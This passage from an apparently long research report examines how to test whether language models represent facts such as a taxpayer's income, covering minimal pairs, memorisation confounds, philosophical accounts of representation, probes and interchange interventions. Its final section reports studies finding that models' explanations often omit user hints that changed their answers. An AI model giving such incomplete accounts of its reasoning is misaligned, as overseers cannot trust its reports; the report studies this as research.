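| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 61 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 but did not adapt correctly more often. A flip rate would have counted its wrong changes as responsiveness.

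Habit may not explain all the repeated diagnoses. Chen and colleagues chose cases where the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses were less than half a percentage point apart. GPT-5 got only 54 percent of the unedited cases right. In cases this close, a model may pick the right diagnosis by luck, and it may change its answer after a harmless rewording. They did not test paraphrases, which would show how often rewording alone changes the answer.

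The quality checks are mostly reassuring. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96 percent valid. But the researchers also used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to screen the pairs, then tested the same three models on them. They kept a pair if at least two of the three models agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. Evidently, confirming a proposed diagnosis is easier than coming up with it.

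Running each pair in both directions would better test whether a model answers out of habit. A model that habitually diagnoses flu would tend to keep that diagnosis when an edit turns a flu case into a rarer disease, but switch readily when the edit is reversed. A model that overlooks small edits would keep its first diagnosis equally often in both directions.

### What a character knows and how the question is worded

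In stories about false beliefs, a single word can partly account for answers that a tester attributes to the target fact. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. John should look in the basket if he saw the move and in the box if he was away.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave such stories to 41 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which crossed four factors. John either saw the move or didn't, and the last sentence began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the." The other two factors were which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. A model that always repeated the place mentioned last would therefore be right only half the time.

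The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended significantly on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for people.

On average, the word "thinks" made the models more likely to choose the box, where the book no longer was, whether or not John had seen the move. It affected people in the same way and about as much as it affected a typical model. This makes sense, because people often say that someone "thinks" something when it may not be true. But a model that had learned only this association could get a perfect score on a test that used only "thinks" and only stories in which John was away.

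Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) examined OLMo 2 13B, one of the best of the 41 models, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. At the end of its first stage of training, the model did better than chance on stories where John was away if the last sentence contained "thinks," but worse than chance if it contained "looks for." Later training improved its results with "looks for."

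They also changed the last sentence to ask about the person who had moved the book. That person always knows where it is, so what John saw shouldn't matter. The model's probabilities still depended on what John had seen, and on the word "thinks." The equivalent error in the tax test would be letting a spouse's income affect the tax of someone who files separately. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so these results don't show whether larger models make the same mistake.

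### How recall causes false failures and false passes

Recall can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose that with probability *r* a model recognizes a familiar problem and gives the stored answer, and that otherwise it works the problem out and is right with probability *c*. If the stored answer is right for the original and wrong for the altered version, its two scores are

original = r + (1 − r)c

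altered = (1 − r)c

A model with *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.9 scores 93 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the altered versions. It can solve 90 percent of these problems, so the altered score is well below its ability, and many of its failures are on problems it can solve. A model with *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2 scores 84 percent on the originals and 4 percent on the altered versions. It can solve only 20 percent of the problems, so most of its passes on the originals are on problems it can't solve.

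The difference between the two scores is always *r*, which measures how often the model relies on recall, not how well it reasons when it doesn't. For o1 on the Chinese puzzles, the difference is 56 points, which would make *c* about 68 percent, more than twice its score on the altered versions. This assumes that both versions are equally hard, which is doubtful for puzzles without a solution. Still, o1 gained 11 points from one added instruction, so it must have been capable of solving some of the puzzles it had failed.

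A model can also pass both halves of a pair by recall. Yan and colleagues published their altered puzzles in April 2025, so newer models may have been trained on those too, along with the answers. The car wash question spread even more widely. If a model from late 2026 gets such a pair right, it may have learned to reason about the changed detail, or it may have memorized the new answer. Only a newly written pair can help distinguish the two.

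A model can also pass falsely by using a rule that works only for easy cases. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that reasoning models' accuracy on logical proofs falls abruptly once the proofs are long enough. With two options at each branch, accuracy levels off near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. A test with only short proofs would miss this drop. But a sound method can also break down on long problems, so failure on long proofs doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut on short ones.

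A tester can check whether recall is helping or hurting a model by varying the wording and the fact separately. In a SARA case that models may have seen in training, Alice earns $39,212. The tester could change her income in that case, then write a new case with different names and phrasing for each of the two incomes. If a model fails only on the familiar case with the changed income, recall is probably interfering with a calculation it can do. If it passes only on the familiar case with the original income, it probably recalled the answer. A model that gets both incomes right in the new wording but wrong in the familiar wording can adapt to a change in income, even though it would fail a test based only on the published case.

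## When is adaptation evidence of an internal representation?

If a model gets every row of the crossed tax test right, including those with misleading figures and a changed tax rate, none of the simpler rules fits its answers. Whether the model represents the taxpayer's income still depends on what "represents" means, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity inside a language model represents a property if it meets three criteria: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

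One of Harding's invented examples is a minimal pair. Given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell," GPT-3 answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she," it answers that the doctor was unwell. One possible explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, but Harding points out that nobody can evaluate this explanation without an account of what representing involves.

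Information is the easiest criterion to meet. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

where X is the fact, R is the state inside the model, H(X) is the uncertainty about the fact in bits, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. If a tester picks one of eight incomes at random, H(X) is 3 bits. A state that differs for all eight incomes carries all 3 bits, while a state that registers only whether the income is among the four highest carries 1.

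Passing a minimal pair shows that the model has some information about income and that this information affects the answer. Only the income differs between the prompts, so if the answers differ by more than reruns can explain, something inside the model must have varied with it. But the same is true of a model that matches keywords. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any system using them to represent it.

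The harder question is whether the model uses the figure *as an income*. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. They are using the map, but not for its information about streets. Similarly, a model that looks up a stored answer when it finds "$60,000" is using the figure, but not as an amount of money to tax.

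Harding's third criterion is the possibility of error, so testers can look for wrong answers that would all be right if one fact were different. Suppose a prompt states a taxable income of $60,000 for 2024, and the model gives the tax as $5,216 instead of $8,253. In separate conversations, it gives the person's top tax rate as 12 percent instead of 22 percent, and the tax on another $1,000 as $120 instead of $220. All three answers would be right for a taxable income of $45,400, which is $60,000 minus the standard deduction. This suggests that the model has a consistent but mistaken value for taxable income. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar argument about a small network that compares facial expressions. If part of the network represents two different expressions as the same, that can help explain a wrong answer.

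Yetman leaves this criterion out because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any part of the city to any other. Likewise, a representation of income should affect more than one kind of answer, such as how much tax a person owes and whether they qualify for a credit.

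### Belief as a pattern in behavior

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when we can explain its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. On this view, believing that someone earns $60,000 consists in a wide pattern of behavior that makes sense in light of that belief.

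Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends this view with a series of increasingly complicated objects. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without mentioning beliefs. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, since we can predict what it will do by saying that it believes the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its internal state to temperature.

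Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so people can tell it they are cold, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition rules out some of the other things its internal states could be about, until the only practical interpretation is that they are about heat in that room.

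Varied minimal pairs work in the same way. If a model's answer just rises with a number in the prompt, we could interpret that number as an income, a price or a speed. If the model also multiplies wages by hours, ignores last year's income and applies the right tax brackets, it is hard to interpret the number as anything but this year's taxable income.

Dennett considers the pattern in people's behavior beyond reasonable doubt. He only hypothesizes that a similar pattern in the brain produces it, though he expects this to prove correct in some form, and he doesn't conclude that each belief corresponds to a separate brain state. An interpretationist can therefore say that a model believes the income is $60,000 without claiming that any particular part of the model stores that figure. Saying that the model has an internal representation of the income is a stronger claim, because, as this report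 uses the term, some particular part of the model must store the figure.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to cases where language models invent a name for something new and then use the name to refer to it. They argue that beliefs and intentions explain these cases more simply than the rival view that models are like libraries, which only pass on what people have written. The strength of this evidence depends on one's confidence in interpretationism.

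They also show that the rival view can explain a lot. A simple program that replaces names at random could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The new sentence is false but meaningful, and the program has no beliefs. So a model's ability to write a new sentence about a new income is weak evidence of belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. Their most serious concern is that a small change in wording can substantially change a model's behavior. If a model gives the tax as $7,912 with one wording and $4,552 with another, the belief that the income is $60,000 doesn't explain its answers well. The paraphrase baseline is therefore also relevant to whether models have beliefs.

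They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case we should look for consistency within a conversation. Or the varied answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

### The lookup-table argument

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the best-known argument against defining intelligence by behavior. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the user replies, the machine repeats the search with the whole conversation so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the user types during that hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster," because the programmers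 did all the thinking.

He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. He says that Martians who processed information very differently from us could still be intelligent, but that a machine that only looks up answers is not. A table of tax questions and answers would likewise pass every minimal pair, although it would use the income only to find the right row.

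One objection is that the machine could never exist. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, its table would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition. This is a good reply to anyone who says that sensible behavior is all there is to intelligence, but it is much less effective against someone who says only that behavior is good evidence of what is going on inside a real model.

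Even a lookup table limited to tax questions would need about 500 billion rows to cover every whole-dollar income up to $200,000, five filing statuses, zero to nine children, and every whole-dollar deduction up to $50,000. A second deduction with the same range would bring the total to 25 quadrillion. If a model correctly answers questions with randomly chosen values for all of these variables, it almost certainly isn't looking up whole answers.

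Dennett makes a similar argument about people. The brain is finite but can learn new words and behaviors almost without limit, so he thinks it must have some compact and extendable system of representation. Block and Dennett disagree about what intelligence and belief are, but both can accept that versatile behavior is evidence about the internal workings of a real system. Others reject Block's explanation of why his machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the reason is its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes.

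Short tests are easier to pass without intelligence. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that used about 200 lines of code to imitate a psychiatrist. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Block suggests that a fairly small table combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people in a conversation test.

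A real network can also switch from memorizing to calculating. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. At first the network got every training problem right but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it did well on both. A tester who used only the training problems could not have told these stages apart.

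Yetman uses results on new problems to argue that language models don't always rely on lookup tables. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on move sequences from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. In another, researchers gave GPT-3 the codes and names of colors from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. When they shifted all the codes but preserved the relationships between colors, the figure was 36 percent. When they scrambled the codes at random, it fell to 13 percent.

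The color experiment is also relevant to structural theories of representation, which require a system's internal states to relate to one another in the same way as the things they represent. A map meets this requirement because places close together in the city are close together on the map. For income, the internal states for $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 might have to be arranged in order. GPT-3's answers are only indirect evidence that it had learned how colors relate.

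Yetman thinks no behavior can prove that a representation exists. Suppose Maha has to pick up her children from school on the way home, by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or she may habitually turn right when lost, which happens to lead to the school. If she fails, she may have had an accurate map but found the roads closed. Yetman therefore recommends examining the inside of the model. An interpretationist can reply, following Dennett, that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in producing behavior, so we need to understand the behavior first.

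### Comparing likelihoods

The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how likely a model would be to pass without using income properly. If "use" means that the model uses the income as an income, and "rule" means that it follows a crude rule such as "bigger number, bigger tax," then by Bayes' theorem

P(use | pass) / P(rule | pass) = [P(pass | use) / P(pass | rule)] × [P(use) / P(rule)]

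The fraction in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio, which shows how far passing the test should shift the odds. The table gives invented probabilities.

| Test | Chance of passing with real use | Chance of passing with crude rule | Likelihood ratio after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair: more income, more tax | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Varied set of pairs and controls | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 to 1 |

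If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, passing the single pair raises the probability of real use from 50 to 51 percent, while passing the varied set raises it to 94 percent. For someone who started at 10 percent, passing the varied set raises it to 64 percent.

Passing the varied set is much better evidence that a model uses income than passing the single pair, because a model following the crude rule almost always fails the varied set. This is true even though a model that does use income is also less likely to pass the varied set, since it has more chances to make an arithmetic mistake.

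Adding more pairs of the same kind helps very little. Ten pairs like the one in the table would give a ratio of only 1.7 to 1, even if the results were independent. They wouldn't be, because a rule that gets one of these pairs right will usually get the others right too.

The 16 to 1 ratio also applies only to the crude rule. Suppose a model without real use has a 10 percent chance of having memorized the whole test, and would then pass with probability 0.90. Its overall chance of passing becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.135, and the ratio drops to about 6 to 1. Newly written questions would raise the ratio again.

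A lookup table like Block's could be built to give the same answers as a model that uses income. Both would then be equally likely to pass any test, a ratio of 1 to 1, so passing would never count against the table. We could reject it only because such a table is very implausible to begin with.

### Consequences, unrelated answers and challenges

Research on whether language models have beliefs offers some ideas for what to include in a varied set. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) treated belief as a matter of degree and looked for several signs of it. It tested models with about 100 million parameters, which are far weaker than current ones.

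The models gave the same answer to a reworded question 70 percent of the time on one set of questions and 26 percent on another. On the first set, they did so 92 percent of the time when their original answer was correct and 61 percent when it was wrong.

Another sign was that when the models correctly judged a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate," they were also right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain," 86 percent of the time. But when they rejected a consequence, they rejected the original statement only 17 percent of the time, although logic requires it. This may be because the models had learned many of these facts separately and hadn't connected them.

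Hase and colleagues then adjusted the models' parameters to correct wrong answers and checked whether unrelated answers stayed the same. For example, correcting a model's answer about which award a person won shouldn't change its answer about where that person studied. Even with the best method, only 48 percent of answers to such questions about the same person were unchanged, compared with 64 percent of answers to other questions.

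We can test for the same signs by changing a person's income. If a single person's taxable income for 2026 rises from $40,000 to $60,000, their top tax rate should rise from 12 to 22 percent, and the tax on their next $1,000 of income should rise from $120 to $220. The deadline for filing their tax return should stay the same. As before, each question should be asked in a separate conversation.

A tester can also challenge the model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a real belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. If the user asks, "Are you sure?", the model has no new evidence and should keep its answer of $7,912. If the user writes, "Sorry, I meant $40,000," it should change the answer to $4,552.

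A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may have lost track of the income, or it may just be deferring to the user. Asking it for the taxable income, as in the crossed test, helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Facts held for one conversation

Hase and colleagues studied facts that a model stores in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. These facts persist from one conversation to the next. By contrast, the model holds the income in a prompt only in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the text, so the income is not available in a new conversation with memory turned off.

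Goldstein and Levinstein relate this to philosophers' distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. They suggest that a model could have occurrent beliefs that change during a conversation even though its weights do not. They don't think a belief has to last, because people forget some of their beliefs too.

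A tax question usually requires both kinds of information, since the income comes from the prompt and the tax brackets come from the weights. If a model uses the 2024 brackets for a 2026 question, it will give $4,568 for a taxable income of $40,000 and $8,253 for $60,000, instead of $4,552 and $7,912. Both answers are wrong, but the model may have used the income correctly. To check, the tester can put the 2026 brackets in both prompts. If the model then gets both answers right, its mistake was in the brackets.

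The crossed test requires the model to temporarily set aside a lasting fact. The model should use a 25 percent tax rate throughout that conversation and go back to 22 percent in the next one.

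## What do measurements inside the model and its own explanations add?

Researchers can follow Yetman's advice and look inside open models such as Llama or Qwen, because anyone can download them and record their activations. Outsiders studying a closed model such as Claude have only its answers and any reasons it gives for them.

### Probes, and facts that go unused

The simplest way to look for a fact inside a model is to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the fact from the activations. For income, the tester runs many prompts with known incomes and records the activations h at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation. Software then looks for weights w and a constant b such that

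predicted income = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true incomes. If the formula also works on new prompts, the activations carry information about income. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the person is married, the probe is a simple classifier.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the fact. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to predict numbers such as a city's area or a person's birth year. In one comparison, a probe trained on the years when people started work predicted their birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. Similarly, a probe trained to predict income from realistic descriptions of people might detect their job titles instead.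 Minimal pairs reduce this risk because only the income differs between the two prompts.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact. The income is in the prompt, so early layers will encode it whether or not the model uses it later. If a model answered "$4,552" to every tax question, a probe could still find the $60,000 income in those layers.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a real example of information that was about equally readable in two models but affected their answers by different amounts. The prompts contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. A formula fitted to the activations recovered which option the sentence named with an R² of 0.94 in the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.96 in the one with 3 billion, where 1 is perfect. But the sentence made the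 smaller model choose that option only 30 percentage points more often, compared with 64 points for the larger model.

Irrelevant numbers in a prompt can also change a probe's estimate. Takagi and colleagues gave models eight questions and answers about other places, then asked for a number such as the area of Sapporo. When the answers in the examples were larger, the probe's estimate for the new question tended to be larger too. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less so in the larger models. They suggest that larger models also retrieve the fact in ways that a linear formula can't capture. In the crossed tax test, adding the $25,000 gift might therefore change a probe's estimate of income even if the model still gives the right tax. This is a guess, because the study's questions tested remembered facts, not arithmetic.

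### Copying activity from one prompt into another

To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. An interchange intervention does this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into its run on another.

For the minimal pair with taxable incomes of $40,000 and $60,000 in 2026, software first runs the model on the $60,000 prompt and saves the activations at one layer and token. It then runs the model on the $40,000 prompt, replaces the activations at the same layer and token with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from $4,552 to $7,912, something in the copied activations accounts for the difference.

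Copying is informative when the software does it partway through the model's calculation. Copying the income tokens at the very start has the same effect as editing the prompt, so it must change the answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) uses this as a check on the software. Copying everything just before the model writes its answer must also change the answer, because by then the model has finished the calculation.

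Even there, an answer of $7,912 is ambiguous, because the copied activity might encode either the income or the calculated tax. The tester can find out which by raising the 22 percent rate to 25 percent, as in the crossed test, but only in the $40,000 prompt.

| What the copied activity carries | Answer to the $40,000 prompt after copying |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the tax | $4,552 |
| The finished tax | $7,912 |
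| The income | $8,200 |

The model can get $8,200 only by combining the income from one prompt with the tax rate from the other.

A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the procedure on many pairs of prompts. They write down an algorithm that the model might follow, make the same swap in the algorithm, and count how often the two agree:

alignment score = (number of swaps where the model's answer matches the algorithm's) / (number of swaps)

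The technical name for this score is interchange intervention accuracy.

The same method can show what controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models the false statement that the capital of France is London and told them either to rely on it or to ignore it. In each of three model families, they found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controlled which source the model used. They found it in models fine-tuned for this task, but it also worked in versions without that training. A model that answers $7,912 when the prompt sets a 25 percent rate may have used the income correctly but applied a rate from memory instead of the stated one.

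### The Price Tagging experiment

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known use of this method on a practical question, a task called Price Tagging. The paper tested Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, followed by a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time.

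Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that Alpaca might be following. All four give the right answer to every question, so no behavioral test could tell them apart. However, each calculates a different intermediate result.

Suppose one prompt has limits of $2 and $7 and a price of $1.50, so the answer is no. Another has limits of $3 and $8 and a price of $5, so the answer is yes. If the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit, copying the result of that check from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 is already below $7. If the model instead stores the two limits as one interval, copying the interval should leave the answer at no, because $1.50 isn't between $3 and $8.

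An intermediate result may be spread across thousands of numbers in the activations, so the researchers used software to search for the combination that, when swapped, made the model's answers most closely match the algorithm's. The table gives the best score for each algorithm and the approximate score for swapping a random combination.

| Algorithm | Intermediate result | Best score | Random swap |
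|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The amount halfway between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Interval | The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that compare the price with a limit fit Alpaca much better than the other two. The second includes the check from the first, so the two are compatible. The results of the checks appeared about a third of the way through the model's 32 layers, a few tokens after the price, and Alpaca later copied them to the end of the prompt.

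Wu and colleagues then tested whether the swaps still worked under new conditions. A swap learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. In separate tests, adding irrelevant text before the instructions or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" gave scores of 0.83. This is good evidence that the swapped activity represents the result of a comparison, not a particular price or answer word.

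These checks matter because the search can find meaningless patterns. When the researchers ran it on a model with random parameters, which couldn't do the task, the best score was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always predicting the most common answer. They even found a swap that made the random model more likely to write "dog" or "give." But its score dropped to zero in every test with new conditions.

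A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The software could miss a result that the model stores in a complicated, nonlinear form, and the researchers might not have thought of the right algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar search for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next in arithmetic. On new problems, swapping what the search found produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version of the model and 12.5 percent in another. The model may not use a carried digit, or it may store the digit in a way that the search can't find.

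### Applying the method to an income threshold

The Price Tagging task is similar to asking whether a couple earned too much for the earned income tax credit in 2020, when the limit was $56,844 with three children and $47,646 with one. If a model answers correctly, its internal state might represent the couple's income, the limit that applies to them, or only the result of comparing the two.

Two pairs of prompts can distinguish between these possibilities. The software copies activity from the second couple's prompt into the first couple's, and the last three columns of the table show the answer the first couple should then get.

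| First couple | Second couple | If it carries the comparison | If it carries the income | If it carries the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child, $58,000 (no) | Three children, $52,000 (yes) | Yes | No | No |
| Three children, $58,000 (no) | One child, $50,000 (no) | No | Yes | No |

The second row is useful because the correct answer to both original prompts is no. If copying produces a yes, the copied activity can't just be carrying the other prompt's answer.

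Wu and colleagues' finding in Alpaca corresponds to the first row. The result of a comparison is a single yes or no, so finding that result inside a model doesn't show that the model represents the income as an amount. A model could represent both, with the income in early layers and the result of the comparison in later ones.

The comparison may also be rough. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when the two quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

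The researchers then tried to predict one Qwen3 model's preferences between lengths. For close comparisons, the true difference in length explained only 2 percent of the variation in its preferences. A formula based only on which number and which unit were larger explained 76 percent. Changing the activity inside the models corresponding to these two cues also shifted their answers in the expected direction. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on a mixture of rough cues than on converting both quantities to the same unit.

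A threshold question can test for this by giving monthly pay. If a couple with three children earned $4,700 a month in 2020, their annual income was $56,400, which was below the limit. At $4,800 a month, it was $57,600, which was above the limit. A model that relies on rough cues could easily answer correctly for $1,500 and $9,000 a month and still fail this pair.

### Later models and tasks

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, later used Price Tagging and four other tasks to predict when a model will make a mistake. They altered the prompts, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign. To judge an answer to an altered prompt, they copied the relevant internal activity from that prompt into several prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If those answers changed as the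 algorithm predicted, the model was probably processing the altered prompt in the usual way, so its answer was probably right. Averaged over the tasks, this method scored about 14 percent higher than earlier ones at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Armstrong's November 2026 study extends this kind of experiment to 22 open models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, though on a different question. It forced each model to answer a question such as "Is chess a sport?" with yes in one version of a conversation and no in the other, then asked another question about chess. This one-token difference shifted the model's second answer. Removing a single direction from the activations eliminated at least 83 percent of this effect in every model. Removing a random direction left at least 75 percent of it in the 19 models trained to follow instructions.

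Models of different sizes used that direction differently. Ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models, but only 28 to 40 percent of it in the largest. Armstrong warns against assuming that a mechanism found in a small model works the same way in a large one. The same caution applies to findings from Alpaca. Current models may also compare a price with each limit, but we can't tell from Price Tagging which of their components do it.

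### Several algorithms can fit the same network

A high alignment score doesn't prove that an algorithm is the only one that fits. In February 2025, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or," which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

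A network can calculate this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both fit the network perfectly. They found 159 perfect matches, counting each place in the network where an algorithm fit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, each with more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. The median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a network rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew from two neurons to five.

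These networks are much smaller than a language model, and nobody can search Llama as exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be different at that scale, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks. This is a reason to test whether the same internal state affects the tax, the top tax rate and eligibility for a credit, since fewer explanations would fit all three.

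How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A model could calculate the 2026 tax on $60,000 bracket by bracket, or take 22 percent of the whole amount and subtract $5,288. Both methods give $7,912 and use the income, so a tester who wants to know whether the model represents income doesn't have to choose between them. But if one of the algorithms that fit uses the income and another uses only a rough category such as "middle income," the tester can't yet claim that the model represents the amount.

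An algorithm may also describe how a model works on some prompts but not on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines a task where a model reads several statements, such as one saying that John fills a cup with beer, and then retrieves one of the details. The proposed algorithm finds the detail by its position in the list, but only 24 percent of the pairs of prompts were interchangeable in the way it predicts. An average score over all prompts would not show which ones the algorithm works for.

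### Do models say what changed their answers?

Asking a model for its reasons is much easier than measuring its activations, and it works with closed models too. If a model tells someone that they owe more tax "because your income is higher," this implies that it would have answered differently for a lower income. Researchers can check this with a minimal pair in which only the income changes.

For tax questions, the explanation would nearly always pass this check, because any model that knows how income tax works can say that income matters. Asking for reasons is more informative when the fact should have been irrelevant. If a model recommends a CT scan for a patient labeled high-income but not for the same patient labeled low-income, and cites only the symptoms both times, its explanation omits the income label that changed the answer.

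In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts toward a particular answer and found that models' step-by-step explanations could consistently fail to mention the bias, even though it had determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended this work to reasoning models in 2025. According to Eftekharizadeh, they found that the models usually didn't mention the hints they had used.

A model could pass a test that looks only for omissions by mentioning every hint, including those that made no difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (October 2026) tested both for leaving out hints that mattered and for naming hints that didn't. They gave models 1,708 trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, along with a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information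 its answer depended on, or "none."

To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer originally but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model had rejected it, or had given the suggested answer and gave it again at least three times without the suggestion. They left out cases where the model had given the suggested answer originally and gave it exactly twice in the four repeats.

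The table shows the results for five of the eleven leading models and for the open model Qwen3-8B before and after training. The last column averages the model's accuracy on the two kinds of cases, so a model that always or never named the suggestion would score 0.50.

| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when not influential | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
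| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most leading models' explanations rarely acknowledged that a suggestion had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini's explanations usually did, but they credited the suggestion nearly as often when it had made no difference. These rates are based on fairly few cases, because leading models rarely follow a wrong suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had only 126 cases in which a suggestion changed its answer.

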